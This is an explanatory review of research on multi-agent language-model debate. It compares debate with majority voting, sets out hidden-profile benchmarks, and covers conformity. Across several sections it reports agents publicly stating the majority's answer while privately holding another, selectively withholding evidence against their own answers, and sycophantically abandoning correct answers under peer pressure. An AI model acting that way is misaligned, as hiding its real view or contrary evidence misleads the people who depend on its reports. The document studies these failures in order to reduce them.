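
Choi and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with stronger models. The vote and the best debate scored within half a point of each other with Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks, and within about one point with three copies of GPT-4 on four benchmarks. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B agents different professional roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored slightly higher than voting in medicine (84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions).

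Some earlier results in favour of debate may have arisen because the software that extracts each agent's final answer from its response sometimes misses a correct one. Using the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original debate experiments, Choi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored higher in grade-school mathematics with debate (75.3%) than with voting (67.0%). When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored higher (94.0%) than debate (88.7%).

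### Why counting answers leaves beliefs unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of belief. Each agent keeps a count, called a Dirichlet count, for every possible answer, and its probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total count. After reading its peers' answers, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each peer that gave that answer.

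Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It reads the answer of one peer, a copy of the same model that is also right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the counts become 4 and 2, and the belief rises to 4/6. If the peer is wrong, they become 3 and 3, and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before.

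This works for any counts. Let S be the agent's total count and p its belief in the right answer, so the right answer's count is pS. If m peers are each right with probability p, they add mp to that count on average and always add m to the total. The expected belief is then (pS + mp)/(S + m) = p. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale.

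An individual debate can still make the agents more confident in either the right answer or a wrong one. They tend to agree more as the debate goes on, but on average each agent is no more likely to be right. The final vote may even get worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, point out that agents who have read the same answers make more similar errors, which lowers the effective number of votes. This may be why the longer debates scored lower.

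The proof requires that an agent's peers hold, on average, the same belief as the agent itself, which is true of identical copies that all read one another. It also assumes that agents count answers and don't weigh arguments, so a peer with a flawless argument changes an agent's belief exactly as much as a peer that guessed. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful discussion. For identical agents, it implies that any improvement in average belief must come from something other than counting, such as an ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. Under different assumptions, Hu and colleagues proved that debate can beat a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents their result alongside the martingale theorem.

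Real agents follow the counting model only roughly. On four of the seven benchmarks, the average accuracy of the Qwen2.5-7B agents changed by no more than about one point over five rounds of discussion. In formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%, apparently because of the discussion.

### Ways to favour correct answers

If debate is neutral because every answer counts equally, a rule that favours correct answers should improve its results. Choi and colleagues tested this by making any agent that gave the correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose to as much as 83.6%, well above the accuracy from voting. No real system could use this rule, since it requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

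They also tried two rules that use the majority's answer as a substitute for the truth. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. In two-round debates where every agent read all the others, both rules raised average accuracy from 73% to about 76%, still slightly below the 76.9% of a simple vote. Both rules push the agents back toward the majority, so they mostly recover accuracy that the debate would have lost.

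Liu and colleagues add the agent's critical judgment to the counting model. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 also examines the arguments and adds one more count to the answer it finds better supported. If this judgment is right 80% of the time, the expected belief rises to (3 + 0.6 + 0.8)/7 = 0.629. If it is right 60% of the time, the belief stays at 0.6, and a less reliable judgment lowers it. Criticism helps only when it is more reliable than the belief the agent already had. Its effect also shrinks each round, because each new count is a smaller share of the total.

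To improve this judgment, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen models on pairs of their own solutions and rewarded them for reaching the correct answer after reading both. The models then did better both in debates and when working alone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, instead trained agents to state their confidence accurately and to take each other's confidence into account. The researchers also started debates from a more varied set of answers, so that the right one was more likely to be among them. Debate with these changes beat both ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks.

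There is also direct evidence that models can weigh arguments. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took correct and incorrect reasoning from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answer, and matched the passages for length. They then showed the passages to agents choosing among a fixed set of answers. With both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, correct reasoning moved agents further toward the right answer than incorrect reasoning did. Counting answers can't explain this difference, because the passages didn't mention any.

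Zhao and colleagues set out the balance that determines whether this ability makes debate better than voting. Debate gains a correct answer when it recovers one that the majority had outvoted or produces one that no agent had given. It loses one when it changes a correct majority answer to a wrong one. If debate recovers six outvoted answers in 100 questions, produces one new one and loses four, it gets three more questions right than voting.

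Four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with debate over eight sets of questions, while a vote among 20 samples with a matched computing budget averaged 71.6%. Most of this lead came from one set of 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Over the other seven sets, debate led by only 0.8 points. With OLMo-3-7B, debate led by 1.9 points overall but trailed by three points on one of the mathematics sets.

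### Advice addressed to a particular agent

In ordinary peer debate, every agent receives the same collection of answers, and no agent is assigned to examine a particular one. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents therefore share answers without properly engaging with each other's reasoning. In its alternative, TrueMAD, every agent writes advice to every other agent before each revision. The advice can support a step in the recipient's reasoning, point out an error, fill a gap or ask a question. The recipient decides what to do with it.

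Bao and colleagues ran four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B for five rounds and then took a vote. Compared with ordinary debate, TrueMAD raised accuracy from 29.6% to 34.8% on competition mathematics, from 52.9% to 56.7% on graduate-level science, and from 76.5% to 78.0% on questions that invite common misconceptions. Individual agents' accuracy on competition mathematics also rose with two other models, from 62.9% to 67.3% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 24.0% to 27.7% with Qwen3-32B.

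The advice made agents better at choosing when to change their minds. In ordinary debates on the mathematics problems, wrong agents were less likely to correct their answers in the next round than right agents were to abandon theirs. With TrueMAD, wrong agents were about twice as likely to correct their answers as right agents were to abandon theirs. TrueMAD also helped on questions where at most one of the four agents was right at first, which a vote would usually get wrong. Agents ended up right on 15% to 17% of these, compared with 7% to 10% in ordinary debate.

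Four agents write 12 pieces of advice before each revision, so TrueMAD takes 68 model calls per question, while ordinary debate takes 20. To check whether the extra calls explained the gains, Bao and colleagues gave two other kinds of group the same number of extra calls. In one, agents wrote general notes on the discussion, and in the other, they criticised their own answers. TrueMAD was still more accurate, by 2.6 and 3.2 points on average, so it seems to matter that the advice comes from a peer and addresses a particular answer. Bao and colleagues did not report a vote without debate, so it is unknown whether TrueMAD would beat asking the same model 68 times and counting the answers.

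## Facts and disagreements that agents do not voice

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate in groups whose agents all had the same information. In many teams, however, each agent knows something different. One may have read a contract and another the delivery records. Each can reason correctly from what it knows and still reach the same wrong answer, which a vote would not correct.

Such a group needs disclosure, in which agents state the facts only they have. It may also need opposition, in which an agent argues against the answer the others favour. An agent can do either without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. A designer who knows which one a group lacks can decide whether to ask the agents for facts or for criticism.

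### A choice that no member gets right alone

Psychologists have studied this problem in people since the 1980s. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes three people who must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows the four facts for B and one for A. The other six facts for A are split among the members, two each. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B, although the group has enough information to choose A. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

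Stasser and Titus expected that discussion would often fail to correct the mistake, because people mention only some of what they know. Suppose each person mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all three know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, and a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. On average, the group hears 4 × 0.66 = 2.6 facts for B and 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.5 for A, so the discussion slightly favors B even though nobody is hiding anything. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which adds to the bias.

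In one experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good qualities and the others had four each. According to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, groups chose A 83% of the time when every member read the full descriptions. When each member read about only two of A's good qualities, the groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most supporters at the start. The students' memories of the candidates were still distorted after the discussion.

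Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, gave a similar task to groups of three, who had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed, not on how much they went over facts that everyone already knew.

### Hidden profiles for language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns the hidden profile into a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that must evacuate before heavy rain returns. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town has offered shelter and volunteers. They also know that North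 Hill has only a school without privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there, so North Hill looks like the worst choice.

Each agent also has one fact that the others lack. One knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts mean that the bridge will soon be unsafe. The third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck, so the villagers can't leave through the tunnel either. That leaves North Hill, which they can still reach by car. The agents aren't told in the prompt that their information differs, so none of them knows that the others lack one of its facts.

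Li and colleagues designed three of HiddenBench's 65 tasks and adapted five from studies of people. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 57, which the researchers chose from 200 candidates. They tested GPT-4.1 agents before any discussion and kept a task only if the agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. HiddenBench therefore consists of cases in which discussion is essential, and it can't show how often such cases arise in ordinary work.

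The researchers tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. After discussion, agents in groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Pro by 45 points to 67.1%, the best result, but still 31 points below its score with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano didn't improve at all. Models that reasoned better alone were not reliably better in groups, and the GPT-5 versions did little better than the older GPT-4.1-Mini.

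People also find these tasks hard. Li and colleagues recruited 96 participants for their three tasks and put them in groups of four with 15 minutes to chat. The share who answered correctly rose from 12.5% before the discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% among people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1.

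### Cooperative and conflictual prompts

Li and colleagues tried three kinds of prompts with GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks. More combative prompts should help if the agents failed because they were too agreeable, and friendlier prompts should help if they failed because they cooperated badly. The third kind dealt directly with information.

| Prompt | Agents that were right | Groups with a correct majority |
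|---|---|---|
| Very cooperative | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| Cooperative | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Constructive | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Conflictual | 1.7% | 0% |
| Very conflictual | 25.8% | 0% |
| Told that their information differs | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Told to share all their information | 46.7% | 46.7% |

The tone of the prompt made little useful difference. Under the very conflictual prompt, about a quarter of the agents ended up right, but they were never a majority in any group, so majority voting would have failed every time. Agents did better with the two prompts about information, but even those told to share everything scored well below the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 reached with all the facts.

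Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. The margins of error are wide, so the drop after 15 rounds may be chance, but nothing suggests that the agents would have reached the answer with more time.

Larger groups generally did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, 25 points in groups of four and less than one point in groups of seven. The larger groups worked on different tasks, though, and there were only five tasks for each size above four. Groups of six also did better than groups of five. In these tasks, each extra agent holds another fact that the group needs, so the result applies to dividing a problem among more agents. Adding an agent with no essential fact might do no harm.

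### Putting the facts on the table

A group can fail because its agents don't share the facts they have or because they don't combine the facts that are shared. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues used software to add everything an agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, this forced disclosure raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Both models could usually solve the tasks once the facts were in the conversation.

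In another version, an extra agent acted as a secretary, summarising in each round what the others had said so far. GPT-4.1 improved only to 24.1%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 71.3%. Since the secretary had no facts of its own, Gemini's agents must have either made better use of what they had heard or shared more after reading the summaries. Agents' failure to share facts was the main obstacle for both models, but apparently not the only one for Gemini.

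GPT-4.1 started at 3.7% in these tests and at 23.3% in the tests of prompts because the sets of tasks differ. These tests used 18 tasks: the three that the researchers designed and 15 drawn at random. The choice of tasks may not fully explain such gaps, since Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on all 65 tasks but only 17.3% on these 18. Comparisons are safest within a single experiment.

Forced disclosure is practical when each agent has a handful of facts, but not when each has read a thousand pages. Li and colleagues therefore also tested a short protocol, exchange-then-decide, in which agents choose which facts to share. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The protocol raised accuracy on the 18 tasks from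 3.7% to 80.0% with GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

The protocol asks for facts and objections together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Asking for objections may help mainly by bringing out facts. In a hidden profile the shared facts favour the leading option, so an agent that has to argue against it is likely to mention the fact only it has. A village leader who needs a reason to doubt West City would probably mention the river or the dam. A version that asked only for facts would show whether asking for objections adds anything.

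Holding the vote until the end may also help. *Listen First, Comment Later*, in strategy+business, describes experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which people in groups made better choices when they exchanged new information before giving their opinions.

### One adversary among four agents

Disagreement can lead people in a group to disclose what they know. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave a hiring decision to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever chose the right one. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose the right one significantly more often, even when none of them had preferred that candidate at first. The dissent was genuine, since members held the views they argued for.

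Li and colleagues prompted one or more members of four-agent groups to be adversarial. With GPT-4.1, one adversary raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, about as much as the group gained when the prompt told everyone to share all their information. A second adversary reduced accuracy to 34.2%. GPT-5-Mini scored zero without an adversary and peaked at 36.1% with two or three, and GPT-4.1-Mini did best when all four agents were adversarial.

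With Gemini-2.5-Flash, one adversary cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. These scores count the adversary's own vote, but the group would still have scored at least 66.7% if the other three agents had stayed as accurate as before. The adversary must therefore have led some of them away from the right answer.

Adversaries probably affected these groups differently because the groups started with different problems. In the weaker groups, agents often agreed on an option before anyone mentioned the private facts, so an objection kept the discussion open. Gemini-2.5-Flash already solved these tasks, and an adversary could only add doubt about a correct conclusion. Because the test covered only three tasks, the best number of adversaries for each model is uncertain. Research on assigned dissenters in other kinds of task also finds both gains and losses.

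### A model of withheld disagreement

An agent may also reach a different answer from the group and not say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of when this silence prevents a group from recovering from a wrong majority. Each agent in the model has a private answer and makes a public statement, and it sees the statements of several others. Four behaviours determine what happens next:

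1. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees may withhold its answer and state the majority's instead. The probability of this is the withholding rate, c.
2. An agent that has withheld its answer may internalise the majority's answer, which means that it adopts the answer privately too. This happens with probability a.
3. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it. The probability is ρ multiplied by the share of the statements it sees that disagree with it.
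4. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r.

Suppose 100 agents in a very large group have the right answer and almost everyone else has the same wrong one. Let a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8. If the withholding rate is 0.3, 30 of the 100 state the wrong answer, and half of those, or 15, adopt it. The other 70 state the right answer. Everyone they can see disagrees, so all 70 reconsider, and 20% of them, or 14, switch to the wrong answer.

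Those 70 statements also influence other agents. If each agent sees three statements, a given statement reaches three agents on average and makes up a third of what each of them sees, so it prompts one reconsideration in total. That reconsideration ends in the right answer 80% of the time. The 70 statements therefore lead 56 agents to the right answer, and the number with the right answer grows from 100 to 100 − 15 − 14 + 56 = 127.

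If the withholding rate is 0.7 instead, 35 agents adopt the wrong answer after withholding their own, six of the 30 who speak up switch, and their statements win over only 24 others. The number with the right answer falls to 83 and keeps falling until nobody holds it. (In the model, other agents respond one round later. The delay affects the speed of these changes but not their direction.)

The two cases lie on either side of a threshold. Each agent that speaks up gains ρr supporters for the right answer on average and is itself lost with probability ρ(1 − r). The difference between these, γ = ρ(2r − 1), is the net correction rate, which is 0.6 here. The right answer spreads if the gains from speaking up, (1 − c)γ, exceed the losses from silence, ca. This is the case when c is below

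c* = γ/(γ + a) = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

Above this threshold, discussion can't correct a group that starts out almost entirely wrong, though a group that starts with many correct members can still end up right. Silence is harmless in the long run if agents never internalise what they say, because a is then 0 and the threshold is 1. If agents are no more likely to be right after reconsidering than if they had tossed a coin, γ is zero or negative and speaking up doesn't help a correct minority.

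### How often agents hide what they think

To estimate these rates for real models, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for its answer twice in every round, once for the group to see and once in a separate query with a promise that no one would see the answer. They then looked at each round in which an agent's previous private answer differed from the majority it could see. If the agent publicly states the majority's answer in 60 of 100 such rounds, the withholding rate is about 0.6. If its new private answer also matches the majority in 45 of those 60, the internalisation rate is about 0.75. The net correction rate comes from how often agents facing disagreement move from a wrong answer to the right one, minus how often they move from right to wrong. The researchers used a Bayesian method that allows the rates to vary between tasks and shows how uncertain each estimate is.

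The main task was a hiring decision between two candidates. Five agents first made their recommendations independently. In each of the three rounds that followed, each agent made a recommendation again and could disclose one private finding from the reference checks. The nine models included GPT-4o-mini and several from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Compared with no instruction, agents withheld their answers less often when they were asked for honest answers and told, "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." They withheld them more often when told that the team valued agreement and would evaluate them partly on cohesion. As the model predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above their threshold. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark, but was unclear on a set of questions that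 required combining several documents.

Models that reason before answering withheld less but internalised more, and their low thresholds left them on the wrong side under all three instructions. When the researchers switched reasoning off or reduced it to the lowest setting, the net correction rate and the gain from discussion rose in all six models they tested.

However, the estimates sometimes count persuasion as silence. If an agent reads a convincing fact and changes its mind, its public and private answers both move to the majority's, and the method counts this as withholding followed by internalisation. In most of the rounds counted as withholding for the reasoning models, the evidence the agent could see favoured the majority's answer, and the agent's new private answer matched it.

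Mansuri and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using software to replace the public answers of four models. When the software made every agent state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared, so hiding disagreement does harm a group. When it published every agent's private answer instead, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers publicly and privately.

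### Honest agents that leave out evidence

The hiring task shows why honest statements of opinion may not be enough. In its hardest version, all five agents know three findings that favour the weaker candidate and one that favours the stronger. Each agent also has three private findings, two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. Each therefore counts four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and recommends the weaker. Because all five agree, they have no disagreement to withhold, yet their combined findings favour the stronger candidate by 11 to 8.

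If each agent disclosed one finding that contradicts its recommendation, everyone would count seven findings for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker. If each instead disclosed the one finding that supports its recommendation, everyone would count three for the stronger candidate and eight for the weaker, and the group would be more confident in the wrong choice. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to share evidence that supported their own answers and withhold evidence that pointed to the right one.

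GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did, even though it was the weaker model. It shared enough evidence to determine the answer more often, but used that evidence less well. A group's accuracy is roughly the share of rounds in which it has enough evidence multiplied by its accuracy in those rounds. For example, a group that has enough evidence 60% of the time and uses it correctly half the time will be right about 30% of the time, slightly more often than a group that has enough evidence 30% of the time and uses it correctly 90% of the time, which will be right about 27% of the time.

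The withheld-dissent model correctly predicts which groups gain more, but it has no variable for facts. It underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, because many recoveries happen when an agent shares a fact that only it had. For the newer AI models in these tests, prompting agents to disclose evidence against their own answer therefore looks more promising than only prompting them to say what they think.

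### What the messages need to contain

Even agents that report their views fully and accurately may leave out what the group needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of a customer who may have received the wrong connector. One agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the right one arrived. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can settle the question by telling each other which type they know about.

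In a fuller version of this task, combining the probabilities reported by Qwen3.5-27B agents gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while an agent that received the underlying facts was right in all 60. Probabilities were enough in another task because several sensors gave independent readings of the same machine's state. Designers should therefore be wary of letting agents exchange only votes or confidence scores, especially when one agent's fact matters only in combination with another's.

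Chu and Shen also tested when an agent should ask before it receives information. One agent had an error code, another had a manual with up to 64 entries, and each message was limited to 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases when the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit, and in every case when the other agent first told it the code. Asking first was unnecessary when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit into one message. However, Qwen3.5-27B misread three of 25 much longer encoded manuals until it had more room to reason.

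Agents can reach a correct decision without having shared their facts properly. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in medicine and disaster response. For example, an emergency team might correctly answer a question about the north side of a city while its shared record contains a false report about the east side, which causes trouble only when someone asks about the east. Groups of GPT, Gemini and Qwen agents answered 64.7% of the questions correctly on average but scored only 43.1% on reconstructing the facts. When all the information was reliable, splitting it among agents reduced the accuracy of the record by about 34%, but reduced the accuracy of the answers by only 7% to 12%. A team that will reuse its shared record should therefore check it separately from its answer.

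### A controller that asks for missing facts

In a long discussion, someone has to notice that a fact may be missing and decide whom to ask. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a controller that directs the conversation but doesn't answer the question itself. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The software then summarises the state of the discussion, including how far the agents disagree, whether the last message added new evidence, and whether the group has become confident too soon.

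The controller uses this summary to choose its next request. It can ask the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's to challenge the leading option or explain a disagreement. It can also ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact or for concise evidence about an option. The simplest controller follows fixed rules, such as asking for a challenge when the group is confident but has heard little new evidence.

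On HiddenBench, this rule-based controller averaged 83% across 12 models, from the very small Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Groups that spoke in a fixed order averaged 26%, and agents that had all the facts but no discussion averaged 70%. Good discussion can therefore help models use facts as well as share them.

Part of the improvement may come from the agents' prompts. Each prompt marks the facts that only its agent can see and includes an instruction to share relevant evidence. HiddenBench's original prompts do neither. The earlier tests with GPT-4.1 showed that such hints can raise accuracy even without a controller.

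The method also includes a statistical check. Before committing to a request, the software tries every possible request on a copy of the discussion and rejects the controller's choice if another would have improved the discussion much more. It sets the allowed difference using past discussions. The resulting guarantee covers only the software's own score for the state of the discussion, not whether the group's answer is right. On the same 12 models, the rule-based controller averaged about 82% without the check and 83% with it, so the many extra model calls seem to improve accuracy only slightly.

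Babu and colleagues also removed each type of request in turn and averaged the effect over four controllers. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, less than one task out of 65, when they removed requests to challenge the leading option. It fell by 3.8 points when they removed requests for new facts, and by 4.6 points when they removed requests for concise evidence from the quietest agent. The effects varied widely, and a controller that could end the discussion early lost more than 12 points when either of these last two types was removed. Asking agents for information seems to have mattered more here than asking them to disagree, although the challenge request also asks for evidence and may bring out some of the same facts.

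## Agents that abandon correct answers to match the group

In the hidden-profile tasks, groups failed because each agent lacked facts that the others had. In ordinary peer debate, every agent sees the whole question. Discussion can still make the group's answer worse, because an agent that has found the right answer may abandon it after reading its peers' answers.

### One question, three rounds

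Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, gave groups of three agents problems like this one. A man is choosing between two venues for a surprise party. The first costs a flat $200, plus $5 per guest for food. The second costs $25 per guest, including food. For how many guests do the venues cost the same? The answer is 10, because both then cost $250.

Suppose agents A and B answer 10, and agent C answers 8. C divided $200 by $25, reasoning that the second venue's price already covers the food. In the second round, B finds this explanation plausible and switches to 8, while A keeps its answer. In the third round, A sees that both peers now say 8, writes that it may have counted the food twice, and switches too. A vote before the discussion would have chosen the correct answer, 10, by two to one, but a vote afterwards chooses 8 unanimously.

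B accepted a bad argument. A conformed, because it had already read and rejected that argument and changed its answer only when the others outnumbered it. In a real debate, it is often hard to tell from the log which of these happened.

### Two measures of lost answers

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) describe four states a debate can be in. In positive agreement, all agents have the right answer, and in negative agreement, they all have the same wrong answer. In positive disagreement, the answers differ and at least one is right. In negative disagreement, the answers differ and all are wrong. The party debate starts in positive disagreement, stays there in the second round and ends in negative agreement.

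The disagreement collapse rate is the share of debates starting in positive disagreement that fail to end in positive agreement. If D debates start in positive disagreement, and NA, ND and PD are the numbers of these that end in each state, then

disagreement collapse rate = (NA + ND + PD)/D.

If 20 debates start this way, nine might end in positive agreement, six in negative agreement, four in positive disagreement and one in negative disagreement. The rate would then be 11/20, or 55%. The name is somewhat misleading because the rate includes debates in which the agents keep disagreeing. A group of three counts as collapsed even if two of its agents end up right and win the vote.

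The negative agreement rate follows the debate from one round to the next. It takes every round in which the group is in positive disagreement and asks how often nobody has the right answer one round later:

negative agreement rate = (NA in the next round + ND in the next round)/PD in this round.

The party debate is in positive disagreement in its first two rounds. At least one agent still has the right answer after the first round, but none does after the second, so the debate's rate is 1/2. Yao and colleagues say this rate measures how often an individual agent abandons a correct answer, but the formula depends on the whole group. It doesn't count B's switch because A still had the right answer then.

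### Debates between Qwen and Llama

Yao and colleagues ran five-round debates using Qwen3-32B (with reasoning mode off) and Llama 3.3-70B. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. For mixed groups, the table uses the better model's score as the single-agent score.

| Group | CommonsenseQA: one agent | Debate | Collapse rate | MMLU-Pro: one agent | Debate | Collapse rate |
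|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% | 81.7% | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| Two Llama | 85.0% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 85.5% | 81.0% | 80.4% | 66.5% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| Three Qwen | 85.5% | 85.6% | 43.4% | 66.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% |
| Three Llama | 85.0% | 84.5% | 49.4% | 62.9% | 65.2% | 36.6% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 85.5% | 85.9% | 43.3% | 66.5% | 73.0% | 27.5% |

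Pairs had very high collapse rates, but accuracy mostly fell by less than two points because most debates don't start in positive disagreement. On MMLU-Pro, pairs of the same model started with a right answer and failed to agree on it in only about 10% of all questions. A pair also has no majority to settle a disagreement. With a third agent, the collapse rate was roughly half as high.

Groups of three beat a single agent by up to 6.5 points on MMLU-Pro, but a vote without debate might have gained as much.

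Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate agents from 0, for reasoning independently about their new answers, to 100, for only repeating what they had read. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, this sycophancy score correlated at 0.902 with the negative agreement rate, meaning that agents with higher scores tended to lose right answers more often. Part of this correlation is built in, because Yao and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to look for answers that changed to match the others, and an agent can't lose a right answer without changing it.

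### Eight levels of agreeableness

Yao and colleagues also varied the agents' agreeableness, using eight prompts. The first tells the agent to put accuracy ahead of pleasing others. The prompts then become steadily more accommodating, and the eighth tells the agent that its main goal is to please the other agents, even if that makes it less accurate. Yao and colleagues call an agent with the first prompt a troublemaker and one with the eighth a peacemaker, although the troublemaker's prompt only permits disagreement. Because the more agreeable prompts also give accuracy less priority, a peacemaker might do worse even when working alone.

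The researchers tried every pairing of the eight prompts, along with agents that had no instruction. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of two Qwen agents ranged from 81.98% to 83.87%, and two peacemakers scored lowest. The best pairing scored only 0.25 points higher than two agents with no instruction. Prompts mattered more when Qwen debated Llama, with scores from 78.95% to 82.06%. The largest gap between the best and worst pairings was 5.9 points, for Qwen and Llama on MMLU-Pro.

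The best groups often combined agreeable and independent agents, and Yao and colleagues recommend such mixtures. But when Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, two troublemakers did best. The top pairing was the best of 45 to 81, so its score was probably partly luck. The evidence against making every agent agreeable is stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture.

Agents echoed one another more as the debate went on, so Yao and colleagues suggest stopping after two or three rounds.

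### Comparing debate with revision alone

An agent may also change a correct answer just because the prompt asks it to revise. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated this effect from the influence of peers. They ran ten copies of a model for three rounds, then took a vote. In debate, each agent read the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In a self-correction control, each agent saw only its own previous answer, with the same request to revise. In a second control, each agent read reasoning that its peers had written about unrelated problems.

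The mathematics questions were grade-school problems with unusually large numbers. The knowledge questions covered college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

| Questions and model | One agent, first attempt | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
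| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Knowledge, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, though for Llama the differences may be due to chance. Debate more than doubled Qwen's mathematics score, but so did letting the agents revise alone, so comparing debate only with a single first attempt would have been misleading. Qwen scored even higher after reading about unrelated problems, perhaps because that text contained useful examples of arithmetic.

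Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mainly because every agent read so much of its peers' reasoning. A single Qwen agent that was allowed to write more and told to check its work scored 66.7% on the knowledge questions using 619 tokens per question, while the debate scored 60.7% using 17,401.

After debate, up to 85.5% of agents gave the answer that had been most common among their peers in the previous round. This figure appears to include agents that already had that answer, so it doesn't measure how many switched to match the group. In a smaller test of Qwen2.5-32B, 95.4% of agents matched their peers' most common answer, but none abandoned a correct answer in the last round.

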